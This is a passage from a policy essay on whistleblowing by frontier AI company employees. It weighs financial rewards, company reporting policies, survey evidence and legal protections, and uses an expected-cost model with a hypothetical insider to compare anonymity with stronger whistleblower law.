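The evidence for rewards is somewhat better. Beri and Baker cite a review of experiments, Wallmeier (2023), which found that financial rewards make people more likely to report wrongdoing. The experiments conflict on whether money also crowds out moral motives. Money does not seem to have had that effect on the 26 pharmaceutical whistleblowers studied by Kesselheim and colleagues (2010), whom Beri and Baker also discuss. The law entitled them to 15 to 25% of whatever the government recovered, but they named integrity, justice and altruism as their main motives. Even with this entitlement, half of them reported stress-related health problems.

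Evidence from real frauds supports the same conclusion. Dyck, Morse and Zingales examined 216 cases at large American companies in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010). Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in healthcare, where a whistleblower can often claim a share of the money the government recovers, compared with 14% elsewhere. Healthcare differs from other industries in many ways, so rewards may not explain the whole gap.

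AI staff are harder to persuade with money. SEC awards are 10 to 30% of the penalties collected, and Beri and Baker think an AI programme might need to pay a higher share because insiders would be risking lucrative careers. The size of the penalty matters just as much. SB 53 pays no rewards, but if it gave whistleblowers 30% of its maximum penalty of $1 million per violation, the payment would be $300,000, which the median Anthropic engineer earns in about six and a half months.

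Judith would get nothing under such a scheme, because a danger that breaks no law leads to no penalty. Only a fixed payment for useful warnings would reward her, and an agency would then have to decide which warnings were useful.

Rewards can also change where people report. Debevoise's *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026), a law firm's advice to companies, describes a Justice Department programme that gives whistleblowers credit only for misconduct the department does not already know about. Debevoise expects this to encourage employees to go to the government before telling their company. That may be sensible in a case of bribery, but with an unsafe model, the only people able to stop the release could be the last to hear about the problem.

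### Is it dangerous to complain internally first?

The National Whistleblower Center, an American nonprofit, advises insiders to be very wary of company channels. In support of this advice, AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) cites a figure that 95% of the retaliation cases the SEC documented involved people who had first reported internally.

This means little unless we know how many people report internally first. If three-quarters do, as among SEC award winners, then internal reporters run about six times the risk of retaliation that others do. If 95% do, as in the survey that Gold cites, they run the same risk as others. The two figures also come from different groups of people, so neither calculation is conclusive. A better reason for caution is that an earlier complaint can reveal a newspaper's source.

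### What the companies promise

OpenAI replaced its three-page whistleblowing policy with a 13-page one in January 2026. The company forbids retaliation, including subtle forms such as isolating someone who raised a concern, and says it has no access to metadata that would identify users of its anonymous line. In *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), AIWI calls the new policy the most comprehensive at any frontier AI company and counts eight of its own 13 earlier recommendations as at least partly met.

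But the policy is weakest where Judith would need it. For misconduct, OpenAI aims to acknowledge a report within two business days and normally to give an update within 30 days. For an AI safety concern, it sets no deadline and promises only to follow up and say when the review has finished, which could be after the model is on sale. OpenAI also says it may check on people 30 to 45 days after some investigations close, but its examples are complaints about matters such as harassment and discrimination. Its definition of retaliation excludes "honest feedback or performance management", and a company that wanted to get rid of someone would be likely to cite poor performance.

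AIWI mainly criticizes OpenAI for not making clear whether staff could enforce the policy in court, beyond the rights they already have by law. Most staff work at will, and the usual disclaimers in their contracts preserve that. The policy gives employees no way to appeal the outcome. Outside the EU, it also does not promise to ask for their consent before sharing information that identifies them.

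OpenAI's appendix for EU staff suggests that the law may protect public disclosure after an employee has reported "internally and/or to a competent authority" without result. But under Article 15 of the Directive, an internal report alone is not enough, so an employee in Dublin who relied on the appendix could go to a newspaper too early and lose her protection.

Companies have made broader promises in answer to a questionnaire. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all said their policies cover credible safety concerns that may not violate any specific policy. Judith's warning would seem to qualify at all three, although no California statute clearly protects it. xAI said its policy covers only violations of law. The company accepts anonymous reports but specifies no technical measures to protect the reporter's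 identity.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind also claimed to fully protect staff who go to outside parties when internal channels fail. The question's examples of outside parties were regulators, accredited journalists and civil-society groups. Taken literally, this is far more protection than American law offers. But OpenAI added a note that its policy specifically protects disclosures to government agencies, and that policy lists media leaks as misconduct. An employee who relied on the questionnaire when going to a reporter would be making a serious mistake.

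Anthropic published a whistleblowing policy in December 2025. According to AIWI, it was the first frontier company to do so without pressure from a regulator or a scandal. The policy covers only suspected breaches of the company's published safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Other complaints fall under policies that Anthropic had not published. Staff can report anonymously through NAVEX's software to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who at the time was Jared Kaplan, or to Anthropic's president if the report concerns the officer's own conduct. An employee who thinks the company has misapplied its safety policy may therefore be complaining to the person responsible for applying it. Anthropic was also the first of these companies to commit publicly to monitoring and reviewing how well its channel works. If it published the results, outsiders could see how many staff use the channel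 and what happens to them afterwards.

Some companies have acted in ways that give staff reason to doubt these policies. The Information reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and others have lobbied against laws containing whistleblower protections, arguing that they could expose trade secrets, although Anthropic supported SB 53. When AIWI campaigned for companies to publish their policies, one company, which AIWI has not named, sent it a cease-and-desist letter.

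### What AI staff know and believe

One of the insiders who told AIWI that they knew little about their company's reporting procedures added that "it feels uncomfortable to inquire about them directly". A former insider said that managers would automatically learn if someone took training on internal whistleblowing. If that is right, an employee might reveal herself by trying to find out how to report anonymously. Publishing the policy is an easy remedy, because she can then read it at home.

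Staff also seem to have little faith in governments. Ganz and Koch, in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI*, describe an AIWI survey of employees at frontier companies. Every respondent was either "Not Confident At All" or "Not Very Confident" that the government would understand their concerns and act on them.

Ganz and Koch do not say how many people answered. People who answer a survey from a whistleblowing charity are also unlikely to be typical, whereas if ten randomly chosen employees had all given this answer, we could be fairly confident that more than 70% of their colleagues agreed. The question also combines doubt that officials would understand a report with doubt that they have the power to act on it, and an engineer may have only the second doubt.

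The answers may already be out of date. Ganz and Koch expect SB 53 to force California to build expertise, and the Attorney General's office had announced it was hiring an AI specialist. Staff who have followed this, or the EU AI Office's first inquiries, might now be more confident.

A new survey may provide better evidence. AIWI designed it with Coventry University for employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta, and plans to publish a report. AIWI asks them what concerns they could raise, what stops them and which channels they would use. Respondents don't have to name their employer. To keep out impostors, the survey includes small questions that only people in the industry should be able to answer. It could be the first survey to cover fear, distrust and confusion together among staff at several frontier companies, though its results will still depend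 on who chooses to respond.

### What holds people back

Legal protection and anonymity are both meant to prevent damage to a whistleblower's career, so such damage is not really a rival explanation to weak law or weak anonymity. A court can award lost pay, but it cannot make former colleagues friendly or persuade another company to hire someone it considers a troublemaker. Beri and Baker point out that frontier AI is a small, tight-knit industry, which makes the social consequences of reporting worse. Anonymity prevents both the social and the financial harm for as long as it lasts.

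Doubt about what counts as reportable is a separate obstacle, and nobody seems to have measured it. LawAI worries that SB 53's casualty threshold is hard to judge and will discourage people from reporting. That is plausible, but the threshold matters mainly to people who intend to rely on the law. A source who writes anonymously to a reporter does not need to know whether her concern meets the definition of a catastrophic risk. A lawyer can do little about an indifferent regulator, but an hour of legal advice can remove much of this doubt, which is why Beri and Baker recommend that a government office for AI whistleblowers include an advice service.

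Of the reasons people don't report, distrust has the most evidence. Doubt that anyone would act was as common as fear of retaliation among the whistleblowers Beri and Baker studied, and all of AIWI's respondents doubted that the government would act. Distrust may well stop as many people from reporting to a manager or an agency as fear does.

Yet distrust often seems to change where people report rather than whether they do. James Ball, who worked on Edward Snowden's documents at The Guardian, writes in Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* that whistleblowers usually approach the media as a last resort. Almost all those he has worked with had first tried an official channel and failed. Beri and Baker found a similar shift among the whistleblowers they studied. Half made their first report outside the organisation, and at least 83% made their last report outside it.

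By the time such a person contacts a newspaper, she has found somebody who is likely to act, so distrust matters less. But she has also left the channels that American law protects, and her employer probably already knows her concerns. Fear of retaliation may well be the main thing that stops her at that point.

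## When can anonymity make up for weak law?

To see when good anonymity protects an insider better than good law, we can assign numbers to her risk of being identified and to the harm retaliation would do her. The figures below are illustrative assumptions, so the important part is how the result changes as they vary.

### The expected cost of a disclosure

expected cost = p × r × (L − w × R)

Here p is the chance that the company identifies her, which is 1 for a named source, and r is the chance that it then retaliates. L is what the retaliation costs her in pay, shares and future work. If she sues, she has a chance w of winning and recovering a sum R.

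Suppose L is $2 million, about what Kokotajlo risked by refusing to sign OpenAI's exit agreement. Retaliation follows identification 60% of the time, which is within the range that Beri and Baker found among famous whistleblowers. Under weak law, she has a 30% chance of recovering $1 million. If she signs her name, she can expect to lose:

1 × 0.6 × ($2 million − 0.3 × $1 million) = $1.02 million

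Under strong law, she has an 80% chance of recovering $1.5 million. The table also covers an anonymous source in a small team, who has a 50% chance of being identified, and one among many readers, who has a 5% chance.

| Source | Weak law | Strong law |
|---|---|---|
| Named (p = 1) | $1.02 million | $0.48 million |
| Anonymous, small team (p = 0.5) | $0.51 million | $0.24 million |
| Anonymous, many readers (p = 0.05) | $0.051 million | $0.024 million |

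If p is an anonymous source's chance of being identified, she does as well under weak law as a named source does under strong law when p × $1.02 million = $0.48 million, or p = 0.47. If p is lower, anonymity more than makes up for the weak law. The value of r doesn't affect this break-even point, as long as it is the same in both cases.

Judith is close to the line. A single clue could narrow her company's suspects from twelve to two, and if the company then picked one of them, p would be 0.5. Someone who leaks a rulebook that thousands of colleagues can open is far below the line.

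The break-even mainly helps people decide whether to work on better tools or better laws. An insider can't change the law, and in this model any degree of anonymity lowers her expected loss. If she talks to a reporter in California, w is usually zero, because the whistleblower statutes don't cover disclosures to the press. A named source would then expect to lose $1.2 million, and the break-even falls to 0.4.

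### How much can the law improve?

The 80% chance of winning is the most doubtful of these assumptions. The International Bar Association's *Are whistleblowing laws working?*, a 2021 study with the Government Accountability Project, looked for retaliation cases in 37 countries. Whistleblowers won 80 of the 379 cases decided on the merits, or 21%. In the American private-sector cases from a single year, they won five out of 16. That is close to the model's 30%, but with so few cases the true rate could be from about 11% to 59%. Whistleblowers won 80% of the cases in Serbia, but there were only 15.

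Better-drafted laws may not raise these rates much. American law met 16 of the study's 20 best practices, tying with Australia and the EU Directive for the top score, yet fewer than one in ten American whistleblowers won their cases. Most of those cases involved federal employees, who have their own statute, so AI staff might do better. If strong law gave a named source only a 50% chance of recovering the $1.5 million, her expected loss would be $0.75 million, and the break-even would rise to 0.74. Judith would then be well within the range where anonymity is the better choice.

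The International Bar Association also found that whistleblowers often "lose by winning", because awards are small and cases are slow and expensive. The model leaves out legal fees. On the other hand, court decisions don't include people who settle. In the 2018 financial year, the federal agency that investigates many private-sector complaints found illegal retaliation in less than 3% of its formal decisions, but 19.6% of complainants got something, counting settlements.

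The break-even also depends on how much the source could lose. It is 0.81 if a source has $5 million at stake and courts still award the same sums. Insiders with a lot of unvested equity therefore have more reason to prefer anonymity, unless the law makes companies replace the shares.

Strong law might also deter companies from retaliating. If it halved r to 0.3, a named source would expect to lose only $0.24 million. Anonymity under weak law would then be the better option only if p were below 0.24, so Judith would be better off with strong law.

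But the money alone probably wouldn't have that effect. Under strong law, each act of retaliation would cost the company $1.2 million on average, about two years' pay for one engineer. Having to take the employee back might deter it more. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Procedures for the Handling of Retaliation Complaints Under Section 806* (2020), which apply to Sarbanes-Oxley cases, officials are supposed to reach a finding within 60 days. A reinstatement order takes effect at once, even if the company objects. A manager who expects the employee back in two months has less reason to fire her.

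### When the company says it did not know

An employer cannot retaliate for a disclosure it knows nothing about. American law therefore generally requires an employee claiming retaliation to show that her employer knew, or at least suspected, that she had made a protected report. This is harder for an anonymous source to show, because she has tried to keep her employer from finding out.

It is enough that the employer suspected the worker of making the report, and she can prove this indirectly. OSHA, the federal workplace-safety agency, investigates retaliation complaints under more than 20 laws. Its manual for investigators gives the example of a complaint about the only lathe in a factory, made by the only person who operates it. In a small work group where everyone knows each other, investigators can generally assume that the employer knew who complained. They can also attribute a supervisor's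 knowledge to a senior manager who dismissed someone on that supervisor's recommendation.

A small pool of possible sources therefore makes Judith easier to identify, but it also helps her prove that the company suspected her. A source among 400 people is harder to identify, but if the company traces her through its logs and then dismisses her, citing poor performance, she may have no evidence that it connected her with the leak.

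To make a claim, she also has to confirm that she was the source. Under Sarbanes-Oxley she has 180 days to complain, and the Code of Federal Regulations requires officials to tell the company what she alleges and summarise her evidence. If the company had dismissed her for another reason, she would lose the case and would have revealed that she was the source.

Under weak law, this matters less than it seems, because the lost claim was not worth much. If anonymity cut w from 0.3 to 0.1, the small-team source's expected loss would rise from $0.51 million to $0.57 million. It matters more under strong law, where a fall in w from 0.8 to 0.4 would raise her expected loss from $0.24 million to $0.42 million and remove most of the benefit of the better statute. EU law avoids part of this problem by protecting anonymous sources who are later identified and by shifting the burden of proof to the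 company.

### Other costs of staying hidden

The model also leaves out whether the disclosure achieves anything. Suppose a named report is twice as likely to lead to action as an anonymous one, because officials believe it more readily and can ask questions. An anonymous report would then have the lower expected loss per successful report only if p were below 0.24, instead of 0.47. Anonymity can also help a report. *Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto Discusses Confidentiality Protections for Whistleblowers* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2025), a post by a law firm that represents whistleblowers, argues that a company that doesn't know who accused it has to answer the evidence and cannot attack the person.

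Publicity can also protect whistleblowers. Beri and Baker suggest that some go public because it makes retaliation easier to see, which may deter it. If publicity cut r from 0.6 to 0.2, a named source under weak law would expect to lose $0.34 million, less than an anonymous source in a small team would. But more than half of the famous whistleblowers Beri and Baker studied suffered retaliation. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers made headlines and brought a letter from 20 members of Congress, but there is no sign that any of the three got their jobs back. Publicity probably protects people best if they have it before the company acts.

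Anonymity can also shift harm onto a colleague. If Judith's company has two suspects and dismisses one at random, her expected loss falls by half, but her innocent colleague faces the other half. If it dismisses both, her anonymity hasn't helped her and her colleague has lost his job too. He may have no legal claim, because the Code of Federal Regulations requires someone who complains under Sarbanes-Oxley to have engaged in protected activity, and he hasn't. California's Section 1102.5 is better for him because it also covers employees whose employer wrongly believes they reported.

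The case of HomeStreet, a bank, shows how such suspicion can spread. Some of its employees had told managers about accounting errors, and in April 2015 the SEC asked the bank for documents. HomeStreet assumed that a whistleblower had prompted the request and tried to find out who it was, according to the SEC's *Financial Company Charged With Improper Accounting and Impeding Whistleblowers* (2017). One former executive had repeatedly denied being the whistleblower. When his lawyer billed the bank for representing him in the investigation, the bank asked several more times whether he was the whistleblower before it paid, according to SEC Actions' *SEC Settles Another Action Involving Whistleblowers*. The lawyer refused to answer and at one point cited Rule 21F-17, which forbids companies to impede communication with the SEC.

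HomeStreet paid $500,000 to settle the case without admitting or denying the findings. The penalty also covered its accounting, so the total doesn't show how much was for the search. The SEC treated the bank's conduct as a violation of Rule 21F-17, even though the announcement doesn't mention anyone losing a job.

### Anonymous filing through a lawyer

The SEC's whistleblower programme combines anonymity with legal protection more fully than anything available for AI safety concerns. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Procedures for submitting original information* (2024) set out how an insider can file through a lawyer without giving her name and still qualify for a reward:

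1. She fills in the SEC's form, signs it under penalty of perjury and gives it to her lawyer.
2. The lawyer checks her identity, reviews the form and submits the information without her name.
3. The lawyer keeps the signed form, but must hand it over within seven days if the SEC asks for it because it suspects she knowingly lied.
4. She reveals her identity to the SEC before it pays her any reward.

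The SEC can question her through her lawyer while she stays anonymous. The risk of a perjury charge discourages made-up claims. The signed form should also let her prove that the report was hers, which was a problem for Judith in Dublin. If the company retaliates, her lawyer can produce a form dated before the dismissal. She would still have to show that the company suspected her of reporting.

According to CLS Blue Sky Blog, the SEC also may not disclose anything that could reasonably be expected to reveal an insider's identity, and it can share such information with other authorities only if they promise the same confidentiality. Prosecutors may have to disclose evidence that helps a criminal defendant, but most of these cases settle long before trial. The SEC's *Information About Submitting a Whistleblower Tip* (2024) explains that an insider who uses the online form gets the whistleblower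 programme's additional confidentiality protections only if she states that she is filing under it, even if she doesn't want a reward.

Filing anonymously evidently doesn't prevent a whistleblower from receiving an SEC reward. Almost a quarter of recipients had filed anonymously through a lawyer, according to an SEC annual report cited in Zuckerman Law's *Anonymous Whistleblowing*. We would need to know what share of all tips were anonymous to tell whether these tipsters did better or worse than named ones.

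Other American programmes protect anonymity less fully. The False Claims Act, which rewards people who expose fraud against the government, has no anonymous route, according to Marcum and Young. The court keeps the case sealed at first, but the whistleblower must eventually reveal her name. Congress gave people who report money laundering a right to file anonymously, but as of October 2025 the Justice Department was refusing to accept anonymous reports, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog. The firm ranks a promise in a statute above one in an agency's regulations, and both above one on its website. By that measure, the EU AI Office's voluntary promise of confidentiality is fairly weak, and SB 53 does not require California's Attorney General to make any such promise.

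Congress could apply the SEC's procedure to AI safety reports, and Beri and Baker recommend letting AI insiders file either through a lawyer or on an anonymous online platform. Lawyers often take SEC cases for a share of the reward. A warning like Judith's would bring no reward, so someone else would have to pay the lawyer, or a nonprofit such as Psst would have to do the work for free. The procedure also cannot increase the number of possible sources when there are only twelve, and an official request for documents can still prompt a search for the source, as it did at HomeStreet.

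### Substitutes or complements?

In the model, anonymity and legal protection are substitutes, so the more an insider has of one, the less she gains from the other. Moving from weak to strong law saves a named source $540,000, but it saves an anonymous source who is one of many readers only $27,000. Halving the chance of identification saves a named source $510,000 under weak law and $240,000 under strong law.

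Anonymity and strong law can still be complements in producing disclosures. Suppose Judith will speak only if her expected loss is below $300,000. Anonymity in her small team reduces it to $510,000, and strong law without anonymity reduces it to $480,000, so neither is enough alone. Together they reduce it to $240,000, and she speaks. A government that tried only one of these reforms might see no change and wrongly conclude that the reform was useless.

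The law can also protect anonymity itself, as Rule 21F-17 did in the HomeStreet case. If a ban on trying to identify sources cut p in a small team from 0.5 to 0.25, it would save the source $255,000, almost as much as she would gain from the whole improvement in w and R. SB 53 has no such ban, and a total one would be unreasonable, because AI companies have to investigate when model weights or attack instructions might have leaked. A narrower rule could let them find out what had leaked but forbid them to look for the author of a protected report. Companies would sometimes use a leak investigation as an excuse to look for the author, and a court would have to decide whether they had.

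### Tools first or law first?

One argument for starting with anonymity tools is speed, since a newsroom can install SecureDrop without waiting for Congress. The software protects a source whether or not the danger she reports breaks a law, and no matter whom she tells. It also prevents harms that courts can't repair, such as an informal blacklist. Stephen Kohn, who chairs the National Whistleblower Center, told the US Attorney General in 2020 that, in the center's experience, most employees will be afraid to report unless they know their identity will be protected. His law firm calls confidentiality and anonymity the strongest protections a whistleblower can have.

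Kohn was arguing for confidentiality provisions in law, though, so his experience supports legislation at least as much as software. His firm also makes its money from programmes that offer such provisions. A tool can remove only the part of p that comes from the source's communications. If careless emails would raise Judith's chance of being identified from 50% to 60%, a perfect submission tool would reduce her expected loss by about $100,000, to $510,000. The remaining risk comes from the twelve names on the access log. Tools are much more useful for documents with many readers, where a careless email might be the only thing that identifies the source.

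People who favor starting with legal protection can answer that many insiders have no anonymity to protect. Someone who has already objected in a meeting, or whose job is to talk to outside evaluators, has a probability of being identified (p) close to 1 whatever software she uses. The experts a regulator most needs to question also tend to work in the smallest teams, which makes them easier to identify.

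Congress could pass a law that looks stronger than it is. The International Bar Association calls token laws "cardboard shields" and warns that they can leave people worse off than no law, because employees take risks they would otherwise have avoided and then see a court endorse the retaliation. In the model, an insider who mistakes weak law for strong law expects to lose $480,000 by signing her name, but her expected loss is really $1.02 million. If she had a 40% chance of being identified, she would have done better to stay anonymous, at an expected cost of about $410,000. A new statute should therefore come with published figures on how many people use it and win, so that insiders don't have to guess at w.
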